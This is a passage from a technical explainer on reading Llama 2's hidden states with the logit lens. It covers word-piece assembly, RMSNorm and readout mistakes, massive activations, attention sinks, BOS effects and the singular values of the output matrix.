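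The words came from Wikipedia articles, each with the 100 preceding tokens as context. From about layer 8, W_E ranked the original word first among all 32,000 tokens with high accuracy. The success rate peaked at over 80% around layer 15, then declined, perhaps because the model was shifting to predicting the next token. In total, 93% of the words ranked first in at least one layer. With typos, which also break words into several tokens, W_E recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at best.

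These layers are in the half of the model where the logit lens gives almost uniform readings on the prompts of Wendler and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues used different prompts and positions, and didn't decode the same states with W_U for comparison. Still, their result is direct evidence that Llama 2's early states can have plenty of readable content, and that it helps to read them with the input embedding matrix.

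Words that can only be written as several tokens have no row in W_E. For these, Kaplan and colleagues fed the hidden state at the last token back into the model as an input vector, in a prompt asking it to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. Llama 2 never receives such vectors as input during training, so to repeat the word, its first layers must treat them much like ordinary rows of W_E. The model failed to repeat about 23% of the words with states from any layer, and it may not represent those words as single units.

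### How the pieces come together

The first step is attention from a word's second token to its first. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention for 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2 7B. In layers 2 and 3 (counting from 1), it is strong, and significantly higher than the attention from an ordinary one-token word to the token before it. In later layers it drops by up to 90%, to below the level for one-token words.

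The MLP blocks then seem to supply the whole word. For words split into tokens, such as "eating" ("eat" and "ing"), the researchers removed the MLP outputs that W_E decoded as the full word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the rate at which W_E recovered the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

The model also uses the assembled word. When asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two, it was right 88% of the time. Removing random outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing the outputs that carried the country's name reduced it to 41%. So later layers depend on the information found with W_E, and a readable vector alone wouldn't have shown that dependence.

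Early layers have to join word pieces whether or not a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. Using only its weights, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found signs of this joining in the first attention layer, as reported in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. For the token "iens", one attention head scores " sap" highest among all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, followed by "Al". These make "sapiens" and "Aliens". This work concerns the current word, whereas the logit lens is used to read off a prediction of the next one.

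Kaplan and colleagues also tried giving Llama 2 new single tokens for multi-token words. Each word needed an input row and an output row, which they computed from the same hidden state using two separately fitted rotations. They then trained the new rows briefly, with the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9% afterward, compared with 52.2% originally. An early state can evidently help to build a usable row of W_U, although the extra training also contributed to this result.

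### What Llama 2 would show with one matrix

Suppose Llama 2's W_U were the same as its W_E. Going by the split-word results, the lens would then often put the current word first around layers 8 to 15. The readings would look much more meaningful, but they would still be about the wrong word. Untying can therefore help explain why the early readings are flat, but the concept's late arrival would keep "flower" out of them either way. (Even this comparison is loose, since a shared matrix would have learned different values.)

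It is also unclear whether untying explains why the flatness lasts so long. One addition was enough in the tick-tock model, and having separate matrices doesn't require the flatness to last sixteen layers. The timing fits a gradual shift from W_E to W_U, since decoding with W_E in the 7B model starts to become less successful at about the depth where decoding with W_U begins to produce English words. But these results come from different texts and different kinds of position. Decoding the same states with both matrices at every layer would be a simple check.

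Using separate embedding matrices can't explain differences between positions. Llama 2 uses the same W_E and W_U at every position in a text, yet the hidden states at a few positions, usually including the first token, are very different from the rest.

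## RMSNorm before each block and before the output

The logit lens applies the model's final RMSNorm to a hidden state before multiplying it by W_U. This step discards the vector's length, and small mistakes in it can make readings look flat when the hidden state isn't the cause.

### The formula

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a cheaper version of LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. For a hidden state h with d coordinates,

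$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the learned gain. The code adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for extremely short vectors. Llama 2 7B has 65 RMSNorms, two in each layer and one before W_U, and each has its own 4,096 gains.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, μ, and adds a learned bias, $b_i$. It divides by the standard deviation, σ:

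$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

Skipping the mean subtraction makes almost no difference in Llama 2. Subtracting the mean removes the part of a hidden state that points along (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden states and this direction. In Llama 2 7B the angle averaged 89.5 degrees, so the part along this direction makes up about 0.01% of the squared length. In a later version of the paper, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with each kind of normalisation, and the angle averaged about 90 degrees throughout training for both kinds.

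The missing bias probably matters more. In a model with LayerNorm, the bias b adds the same vector of scores, W_U b, to every lens reading. In GPT-2 these scores partly reflect how common each token is, so even a hidden state unrelated to W_U gets a reading shaped by token frequency. Llama 2 has no such bias, so its layers have to write token frequencies into the hidden state. Until they do, the reading can be flatter than a crude guess based on frequency.

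### Each block reads a normalised copy

With the normalisation written out, the two blocks of a layer compute

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell))$$

The two RMSNorms have different gains, and the attention block also uses normalised copies of the states at earlier positions. The model adds both blocks' outputs to the residual stream without normalising the sum. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum after every block, which reset its length. In Llama 2 the length can keep growing, and a large coordinate stays large until some block cancels it.

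Hugging Face's code adds the attention output to the stream, then uses the layer's second RMSNorm to normalise a copy of the sum for the MLP. The code's name for this RMSNorm, "post_attention_layernorm", makes the order easy to misread, as does besthub.dev's *Analysis of LLaMA Model Architecture in the Transformers Library*, which describes a layer as having an RMSNorm "before and after attention".

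Wendler and colleagues write that because of RMS normalisation, all of Llama 2's hidden states lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. This is true only after the division and before the gain. The hidden states themselves can have any length, and the gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, from 2025, uses the resulting ellipse to identify which model produced a set of outputs.) The measurements by Gupta and colleagues show how far apart these lengths are in the 7B model, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 64:

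| Vector | Mean length | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 44.3 | 3,288 |
| After the division (from the formula) | 64 | 64 |
| After the attention block's gain | 26.2 | 38.1 |
| After the MLP block's gain | 17.3 | 30.8 |

The average hidden state is shorter than 64, so the division usually lengthens it, while the longest is about 51 times the sphere's radius.

The error doesn't affect Wendler's results, because token energy depends only on directions and the lens normalises the states. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) repeats the error, saying that normalisation at layer boundaries explicitly constrains the stream's length. The lengths may well cluster, as that paper reports for seven models, but RMSNorm doesn't force them to, because it works on a copy of the stream.

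### The lens can't show length

Multiplying a hidden state by a positive number α also multiplies its root mean square by α, and the two cancel:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha h)_i = g_i\,\frac{\alpha h_i}{\alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i$$

Two states that point in the same direction, one of length 10 and the other of length 100, therefore give the same reading, so a confident reading reflects only the state's direction. The next block doesn't receive the length either. It is safe to assume that growth has little effect on that block only when the whole vector grows in proportion. A single huge coordinate increases the divisor and shrinks all the others, so it isn't safe to rely on the conclusion of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that one coordinate can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes.

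Length still matters for what happens later, because it determines how far a new addition can turn the state. Suppose a block adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to the existing state and pointing exactly along some token's row of W_U. Using the 70B model's width and average row length, and treating the rest of the state as a random direction, we get:

| Length of the state before the addition | Angle it turns | Token's logit | Token's probability |
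|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7° | 13.7 | about 90% |
| 100 | 0.57° | 1.4 | 0.004% |

The same addition makes the token a near-certain prediction when the residual stream has a small norm, but raises its probability only slightly above the uniform 0.003% when the norm is large.

If the stream grows with depth, an addition of a given size should change the reading most in the early layers. The growing stream therefore can't explain the long flat phase, because even a small addition along the row for "flower" would show up there. Evidently the early layers write mostly in other directions, at least at ordinary positions, where no very large component already dominates the stream.

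### How much the stream grows

Some of the growth in the hidden state's length follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a sum of unrelated vectors of length 1. Their squared lengths add up, so after n additions the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 8 for the 7B model's 64 additions. To overwrite what is in the stream, a later block must write a vector about as long as the stream, so the additions also get longer. Since training penalises large weights, the paper suggests that the extra length comes from the gain at the block's input.

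Llama 2's gains fit this explanation. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that the average gain before the MLP blocks of the 7B model rises almost steadily from the first layer to the last. They interpret the rise differently, as a code that gives each block information about its depth in the network. Both explanations could be true, and the rise alone doesn't favor either.

Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states grow with depth in all seven models they studied, including Llama 2 7B. They plot this growth by layer but tabulate only the averages over all layers, which range from 12.1 for Llama 3 8B to 812 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. Llama 2 7B's average is 44.3, towards the low end.

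For other models, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyses. Srivastava and Kanan describe growth by orders of magnitude. The difference may come from which layers and positions each study includes, because a few extremely long states can raise an average a lot.

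Growth of this size isn't enough to stop the input token from being the top prediction. In the hypothetical Llama 2 70B with a single shared embedding matrix, the input token started with a logit of 138. If the stream became 4.4 times as long and nothing removed the starting vector, that logit would still be about 31, which is more than enough to give the token a probability near 1. In tied models where the echo fades, the layers must therefore cancel it or write something stronger.

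The size of each addition relative to the stream also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, this relative size drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, its readings should change slowly through most of the second half and faster at the end. That fits the late rise of the Chinese word but doesn't explain the low probabilities before the middle.

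### The final gain

During training, the final RMSNorm receives only last-layer states. If one coordinate is usually large in those states but carries little information about the next token, training can give it a small gain. The lens will then also scale down any useful information that an early state holds in that coordinate.

No published measurement isolates this effect in Llama 2, but the gains inside the layers give a rough idea of its size. RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square, which doesn't change the state's direction, so any change in direction comes from the gain. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the gains before the attention blocks rotate the state by 17 degrees on average, and those before the MLP blocks rotate it by 23 degrees.

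Suppose the final gain turns an early state by a similar angle, in a direction unrelated to the token's row. A logit of 11.5, which gave a token half the probability in the earlier random-vector estimate, would fall to about 11.0 or 10.5, and the token's probability would fall to 37% or 27%. This could easily change the order of two close candidates, but it is far too little to make a confident prediction nearly uniform. The exception would be information concentrated in a few coordinates with unusual gains. Srivastava and Kanan found such coordinates in Llama 2 7B, where about 99% of the gains follow one common trend with depth and about 1% are outliers.

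### Mistakes in the readout

Leaving out the final RMSNorm makes the logits proportional to the length of the hidden state. If a state in the 7B model has a length of 10 instead of the normalised 64, a token's logit falls from 11.5 to 1.8 and its probability from 50% to 0.02%. The early layers then seem to contain no prediction because their hidden states are still short. *Backward Lens* (2024) describes the same problem with gradients in GPT-2. Vectors of almost zero length all gave much the same tokens as the zero vector, and normalising them first brought out more tokens related to the correct answer, "Paris".

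A subtler mistake is to use the RMSNorm of the block that reads the state next, instead of the final one. In the 7B model, this gives vectors with an average length of 26 for attention blocks and 17 for MLP blocks. If the final gain leaves the length near 64, switching to an attention block's gain would cut the token's probability from 50% to 0.3%, and switching to an MLP block's gain would cut it to 0.06%. The MLP gains also rise with depth, so using them would make the readings especially flat in the early layers and sharper later, which is the same pattern that needs explaining in Llama 2.

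Descriptions of the lens often leave unclear which normalization is applied. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) study how newer models count the letters in a word, and argue that late layers suppress the correct count. Before projecting each hidden state onto the vocabulary, they apply "the corresponding normalization". If they mean each block's own RMSNorm, the probabilities they compare across layers depend partly on each block's gains. They also patched activations, so their argument doesn't rest on the lens alone.

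The gain can be folded into W_U by multiplying each column by the corresponding gain. The new matrix produces the same logits from a state that has only been divided by its RMS. Cancedda folds in the gain of every RMSNorm in Llama 2. Using the folded matrix with an RMSNorm that still has its gain applies the gain twice. Folding also changes the lengths and directions of the rows, so cosines computed with the original W_U aren't comparable with those from the folded one.

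The result also depends on where in a layer the stream is read. Datta and colleagues read it both before the attention block and before the MLP. The state before attention in layer 9 is $h_8$, so a plot labelled "layer 9" may show the output of layer 8. A reading just before the MLP leaves out that layer's MLP output, and in Llama 2 the MLP blocks seem to supply the whole word when a word is split into several tokens. In vLLM, a library for running language models efficiently, a Llama layer returns its MLP output and the rest of the stream as two separate vectors, so decoding only the first gives $m_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$.

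The last layer has a trap of its own. Hugging Face's Llama code normalises the state after the final block, so the "last_hidden_state" that the model returns is no longer the raw $h_L$. The last entry in the separate list of hidden states is probably this normalised vector too. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* cautions that the two don't match in every model, so it is worth comparing them. If a researcher applies RMSNorm again, the result is

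$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))_i = \frac{g_i^2\,\hat h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(g \odot \hat h)}, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

where $g \odot \hat h$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The second division does no harm to the direction, but each gain now counts twice. If all the gains were equal, the second pass would change nothing, so the damage depends on how uneven they are.

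The length of a returned vector doesn't reliably show whether the library has normalised it. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports lengths of around 140 for final-layer states in Llama 3.1 8B, where dividing by the RMS alone would give 64. These could be raw states or normalised states multiplied by the gain.

A better test is to compare the lens's logits at the last layer with the model's own, which should match up to rounding. This catches a final RMSNorm that is missing or applied twice, but not a lens that uses a block's own RMSNorm gain in place of the final one only at earlier layers.

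## Massive activations and attention sinks

At a few positions in a text, two of the 4,096 coordinates in a Llama 2 7B hidden state are thousands of times larger than most of the others. Sun and colleagues call these values massive activations, and their working definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. These values almost entirely determine the number that RMSNorm divides by, so at these positions the rest of the state has almost no effect on the lens's output.

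### Where they appear

Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through the 7B and 13B models. The massive activations always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only at certain tokens.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 | a few fixed ones |
| Tokens | the first token, and the first full stop or newline | the first token | the first token, delimiters, some words such as "of", some numbers |
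| First appear after | layer 2 | layer 4 | layer 9 |
| Two largest values | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1,264 and 781 | largest above 15,000 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | not given |

In the 7B model, the values stay almost constant until layer 30. The chat versions have them in the same places and at similar sizes.

The layer for the 70B model is less certain. Sun and colleagues list that model with 60 layers and a width of 6,656, which are the dimensions of a first-generation Llama model. This may only be an error in the table.

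Massive activations differ from the "outlier features" found in earlier research, which are coordinates with fairly large values (above 6) at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier features in the 7B model, and neither coordinate 1415 nor coordinate 2533 is among them. Outlier features could also distort the lens's readings, even at ordinary positions, but much less than massive activations do.

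### What happens when they are changed

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, as well as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity (WikiText) | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity (WikiText) | 13B accuracy |
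|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized coordinates to zero did no harm. So the model depends on the massive activations but hardly uses the small differences in their values between texts. Sun and colleagues compare these activations to a bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input. A better lens would therefore recover little about the text from these two coordinates.

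### How one MLP block produces them

In the 7B model, the massive activations come from the MLP block of layer 2. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026; a different Sun) traces where they appear and where they are removed. The MLP of layer 31 writes almost the same values with the opposite sign, which returns the state to a normal size. In the 13B model, the MLP of layer 39 and the attention block of layer 40 cancel them.

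An MLP block in Llama 2 multiplies its normalised input by two matrices, called gate and up, and passes the gate result through a smooth nonlinear function. It then multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and a third matrix, down, maps the products back to length d. In layer 2, a few matching rows of gate and up point in nearly the same direction, and for the tokens in question the nonlinear function changes almost nothing. The block therefore multiplies a number by roughly itself. For a massive coordinate k, the output is approximately

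$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\hat h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(s,\hat h)$$

where $\hat h$ is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. The square makes the block selective, since a token with a tenth of the cosine gets only a hundredth of the output.

All massive coordinates share nearly the same s, so they should grow and shrink together. The earlier measurements fit this well. Over the 100 sequences, the two largest values in the 7B model averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each 5.5% of the magnitude of its average.

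Very few weights are involved in producing massive activations. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) set rows of the gate and up projection matrices to zero in the layer where massive activations arise. Zeroing as few as three rows noticeably damaged the Llama models. When they instead zeroed all rows but one, Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters performed nearly as well as before.

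The first token reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in first position in the 7B model, and 31,887 of the 32,000 produced massive activations. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose input embeddings hardly changed during training.

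Full stops and newlines seem to develop massive activations in a similar way to first tokens. Their input embeddings align with the RMSNorm gains in the early layers, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long, and many attention heads then make a full stop attend mostly to itself. This is a good explanation of why delimiters behave like first tokens, but it doesn't explain why only the first delimiter does so in the 7B model. Later full stops may attend partly to the first one.

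### The effect on a reading

When a prompt to the 7B model contains a full stop, there are four massive activations, two at each of two tokens. The four largest values that Sun and colleagues list are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, but they don't say which token each value belongs to. To calculate what RMSNorm does at these tokens, we need to know whether 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the same one.

The two largest values must be in different coordinates, because one is positive on average and the other negative, and the formula above gives a coordinate the same sign at every token. They must also be at the same token. If they were at different tokens, the fixed ratio between the coordinates would require a third value of at least 1,547, but the third largest is only 802. The remaining pair, 802 and 477, also fits the fixed ratio, since 2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68.

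For the token with the larger pair, the root mean square is

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2}{4096}} \approx 47.6$$

This leaves out the other 4,094 coordinates. If their combined length equaled that of the average 7B hidden state, which Gupta and colleagues measured at 44.3, they would add only 0.02% to the squared length. The next table shows the state after the division but before the final gain.

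| | Token with the larger pair | Token with the smaller pair |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | 2,622 and −1,547 | 802 and −477 |
| Root mean square | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| The same two after the division | 55.1 and −32.5 | 55.0 and −32.7 |
| A coordinate of 0.2 after the division | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The two tokens' vectors differ in magnitude by more than a factor of three, but RMSNorm makes them almost identical. It also removes most of the 5.5% variation between texts, because the two coordinates vary together and RMSNorm discards length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the vectors of such tokens in the 7B model and found that they vary before the layer-2 MLP, but that their cosine similarities approach 1 after it.

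The rest of the state still contains what the model has written there, but the lens hardly shows it. In a state of average length, RMSNorm would turn a coordinate of 0.2 into 0.29, 69 times its value at the token with the larger pair. Suppose part of the state would give "flower" a logit of 11.5 at an ordinary position, enough for half the probability in the earlier estimate. At the token with the larger pair, the same part adds only 0.17 to the logit, which raises the probability of "flower" by less than a fifth. At the other token it adds 0.55. The probability of "flower" stays close to one in 32,000 at both tokens unless the constant part of the reading raises it.

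The final gain could change the constant reading, and no published figures give the gain for these two coordinates. But it can't easily restore information about the text. The model applies the gain after the division, so even a gain of zero at both coordinates would leave the other 4,094 as small as before. All logits would then be close to zero and the reading almost perfectly uniform. The flatness of the actual reading depends on how strongly the two coordinates affect the logits through W_U, and this direction affects them only weakly.

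Setting the two coordinates to zero in a copy of the state, just before applying the lens, would bring the rest back to a normal scale. The model would be unaffected because it still runs on the original. The resulting distribution over the vocabulary might still be flat, as in other early readings.

### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations also receive a very large share of the model's attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to make models process very long texts with limited memory. The obvious method is to keep only the most recent tokens available to the attention blocks. This worked until the first tokens of the text dropped out, and then the models' performance collapsed.

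On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. When it could attend to the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks because they receive a lot of attention although they mean little for the prediction.

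Their explanation starts from the softmax inside attention. Each head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can see. In the 7B model these have 128 numbers each, and the weight on position i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{128}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{128}}}$$

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. If a head scores 50 earlier tokens at −5 each and there is no sink, each token gets a weight of 2%, and the head adds the average of 50 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. A sink with a score of 1 would take 89% of the weight and leave about 0.2% for each of the other tokens. The first token is a convenient sink because all later tokens can attend to it.

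Massive activations make it easy for Llama 2's attention heads to use sink tokens. A head computes its keys from the normalised state, which is almost the same vector at a sink token in every text, so the key barely changes either. The model then only needs to learn queries that match this key when no other key matches better. Sun and colleagues found that in the 7B model, attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores for the sink tokens are slightly positive.

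Massive activations also appear just before attention sinks do. They first appear after layer 2, so layer 3 is the first layer they can affect. Xiao and colleagues averaged the 7B model's attention over 256 sentences and found that layers 1 and 2 (0 and 1 in their numbering) mostly attend to nearby tokens, while later layers attend heavily to the first token.

The value vectors at the sink tokens are nearly constant too. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun and colleagues isolated what "Summer" and the first full stop contributed to the attention output. This contribution was nearly identical at all later positions and very similar in other prompts.

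### Which readings they distort

RMSNorm normalizes each position separately, so massive activations at the first token can't shrink anything in the state at the last token. They directly affect the lens only at the sink positions. In the 7B model, these are the first token and the first full stop or newline, where the large values are present after layers 2 to 30. Once the MLP of layer 31 has cancelled them, the lens works at these positions as it does elsewhere.

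So massive activations don't explain the flat early readings that Wendler and colleagues got from the last token of each prompt, usually a quotation mark. This is less obvious for the 70B model, where more kinds of token have massive activations, including delimiters. But in layers 41 to 70 the lens gave the English equivalent of whichever word the prompt asked for, whereas a position dominated by massive activations would have given nearly the same tokens for every prompt.

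The sinks also affect ordinary positions indirectly. At every layer from the third on, attention adds their nearly constant contribution to the state at every later position, which may push the readings there towards the same few tokens or towards no particular token. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an early reading comes from this effect. It could partly explain why readings at different positions resemble each other, but it doesn't divide the rest of the state by 47.6.

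The last token can itself be an attention sink. If a prompt to the 7B model is a single sentence ending in its only full stop, the position that predicts the next token has massive activations. The text-specific part of each block's normalized input is then far weaker than usual from layer 3 to layer 31, and returns to a normal scale only at layer 32. The lens would probably show nothing useful at that position until the very end, even if it gives good readings one token earlier.

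Averages over positions can mislead for the same reason. The two sink states in the table have lengths of about 3,044 and 933. In a 128-token text, they would add about 31 to the average length of a hidden state. That is most of the 44.3 that Gupta and colleagues report, though the effect on their figure depends on how long their texts were. Similarly, averaging entropy over all positions of a short prompt mixes ordinary readings with one or two that hardly depend on the text.

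### The BOS token moves the first sink

Llama 2's tokenizer normally puts a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of the text. Sun and colleagues switched this off in most of their experiments, so their "first token" is the first word or word piece of the text. They report that adding BOS doesn't change the locations of the massive activations in the 7B and 13B models. "Locations" here means positions in the sequence, and the first position now holds BOS instead of the first word, which moves to the second.

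Oh and colleagues describe how this affects the words in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." They ran the 7B model without BOS, with BOS in front, and with BOS somewhere after the first full stop.

| 7B prompt | BOS | "Summer" | First full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | – | massive | massive |
| BOS in front | massive | ordinary | massive |
| BOS after the first full stop | ordinary | massive | massive |

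(The paper doesn't state the last two entries of the bottom row, but they follow because a token inserted later can't affect earlier positions.) The 13B model behaves the same way, except that its full stop never has massive activations. In Llama 2, the first position is what matters, and BOS has no special effect elsewhere.

Llama 2's training may explain this. According to Xiao and colleagues, Meta added BOS to the texts before cutting them into training sequences. Most sequences therefore began with a random token from the middle of a text, and the model had to learn to use whatever token came first.

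This isn't a general rule for language models. In Llama 3, Oh and colleagues found massive activations at BOS wherever they inserted the token. In Mistral-7B without BOS, only the first full stop had them, and it lost them when BOS was put in front. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found none in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B without BOS, but adding BOS produced them.

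The lens can read the first word of an input only if a BOS token precedes it, because the word then has an ordinary hidden state. When Llama 2 is given a single word without BOS, the word's position becomes the attention sink, and projecting its state after layer 10 onto the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about the word.

BOS can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer, and therefore its reading, is the same in every text. This would be true even without massive activations. Near-constancy is more remarkable at tokens that vary. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B partly because it uses no BOS. Across inputs from several tasks, the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction after the layer where massive activations emerge.

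### Why models form them

Xiao's softmax argument explains why a sink is useful, but not why it would need values in the thousands. To test the idea that massive activations act as biases, Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models, which performed equally well. The standard model developed massive activations, and so did one with a special learned token at the start of every sequence. The third, which had an extra learned key and value vector in each head, did not. A further model with both extra vectors fixed at zero developed massive activations again.

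That last result is evidence that models need the constant vector a sink contributes, as well as a place to put unneeded attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a competing view from earlier work, in which the sink absorbs surplus attention and contributes nothing through its values. The GPT-2 experiment is some evidence against that view, but a small model trained on about two billion tokens can't settle the question for Llama 2.

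Sun, Canziani and colleagues did similar experiments at a more relevant size. They trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one feature at a time. They measured sinks as the share of attention heads in which one position in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
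|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models keep their sinks even when their massive activations shrink by most or nearly all of their size, so sinks don't depend on them. Conversely, the model in the last row has few sinks but values ten times larger than usual. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of how current models normalise, and that neither is necessary for good predictions.

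The gate in the fourth row depends on the current hidden state and can reduce a head's output when the head has nothing to add, which makes a sink unnecessary. The last row suggests that sinks keep attention away from distant tokens. When training includes predictions early in a text, many heads learn to focus on nearby tokens and send their remaining attention to the first token.

This doesn't contradict the finding that setting the massive activations of the finished Llama 2 to zero destroys the model. A model that has learned to rely on massive activations for its sinks can't do without them, while one trained differently from the start learns another way. Even a finished model may not need the sink's direction to be so rigid. When Shi and colleagues masked some high-gain coordinates in the attention input of Qwen3-4B, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose slightly, from 53.77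 to 54.32.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason for the large values that applies only during training. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which flow backwards through the connections the model uses to make predictions. A token that receives attention from everywhere therefore also receives gradients from everywhere. RMSNorm divides the gradients it passes back by the state's root mean square, so they are weaker when the state is very long. With the numbers above, gradients at the token with the larger pair would be about 69 times weaker than at a state of average length. On this view, massive activations protect the sink token from being changed too much. A training change called V-scale, which weakens the gradients through the value vectors, strongly suppressed massive activations and left the sinks in place, as the theory predicts.

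The role of weight decay is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the growth of massive activations during training to weight decay, but when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7B model without it, the largest value rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

The extra RMSNorm does not always prevent massive activations either. The Gemma 2 models have one after each block, but Oh and colleagues still found extremely large values at the BOS token in the 2B and 9B versions. The learned gain can make the normalised output large again.

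None of these experiments applied the logit lens. In a version of Llama 2 without massive activations, the readings at the first token and the first full stop should depend on the text. The early readings at other positions would probably stay about as flat as they are now.

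## Directions the output matrix hardly reads

The lens's output at a token with massive activations depends on how strongly W_U responds to their direction. Cancedda used singular value decomposition to measure W_U's response to every direction in Llama 2's hidden states.

### Singular values

The decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions for a matrix and gives each one a number, its singular value. For the 7B model's W_U there are 4,096 directions. Moving the normalised state by one unit along direction i moves the list of 32,000 logits by a distance $\sigma_i$, the singular value. If the state has a component $c_i$ along each direction, the squared length of the whole list of logits is

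$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2$$

A component along a direction with a small singular value therefore has little effect on any logit.

In the tick-tock model with separate matrices, W_U has the rows (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). Its singular values are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The input vector for "tick", (2, 0, 0, 0), lies in the directions with a singular value of 0, so W_U maps it to zero.

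Every direction in the hidden state affects Llama 2's logits through W_U, but some affect them much less than others. In the 13B model, Cancedda found one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that drops steeply only at the end. The 7B and 70B models look similar. The direction with the largest singular value closely tracks how common each token is. Llama 2's layers have to write token frequencies into the hidden state themselves, and apparently they can do most of this along a single direction.

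One direction dominates W_E less. Its largest singular value is only about twice the second, and more of the later ones are fairly large.

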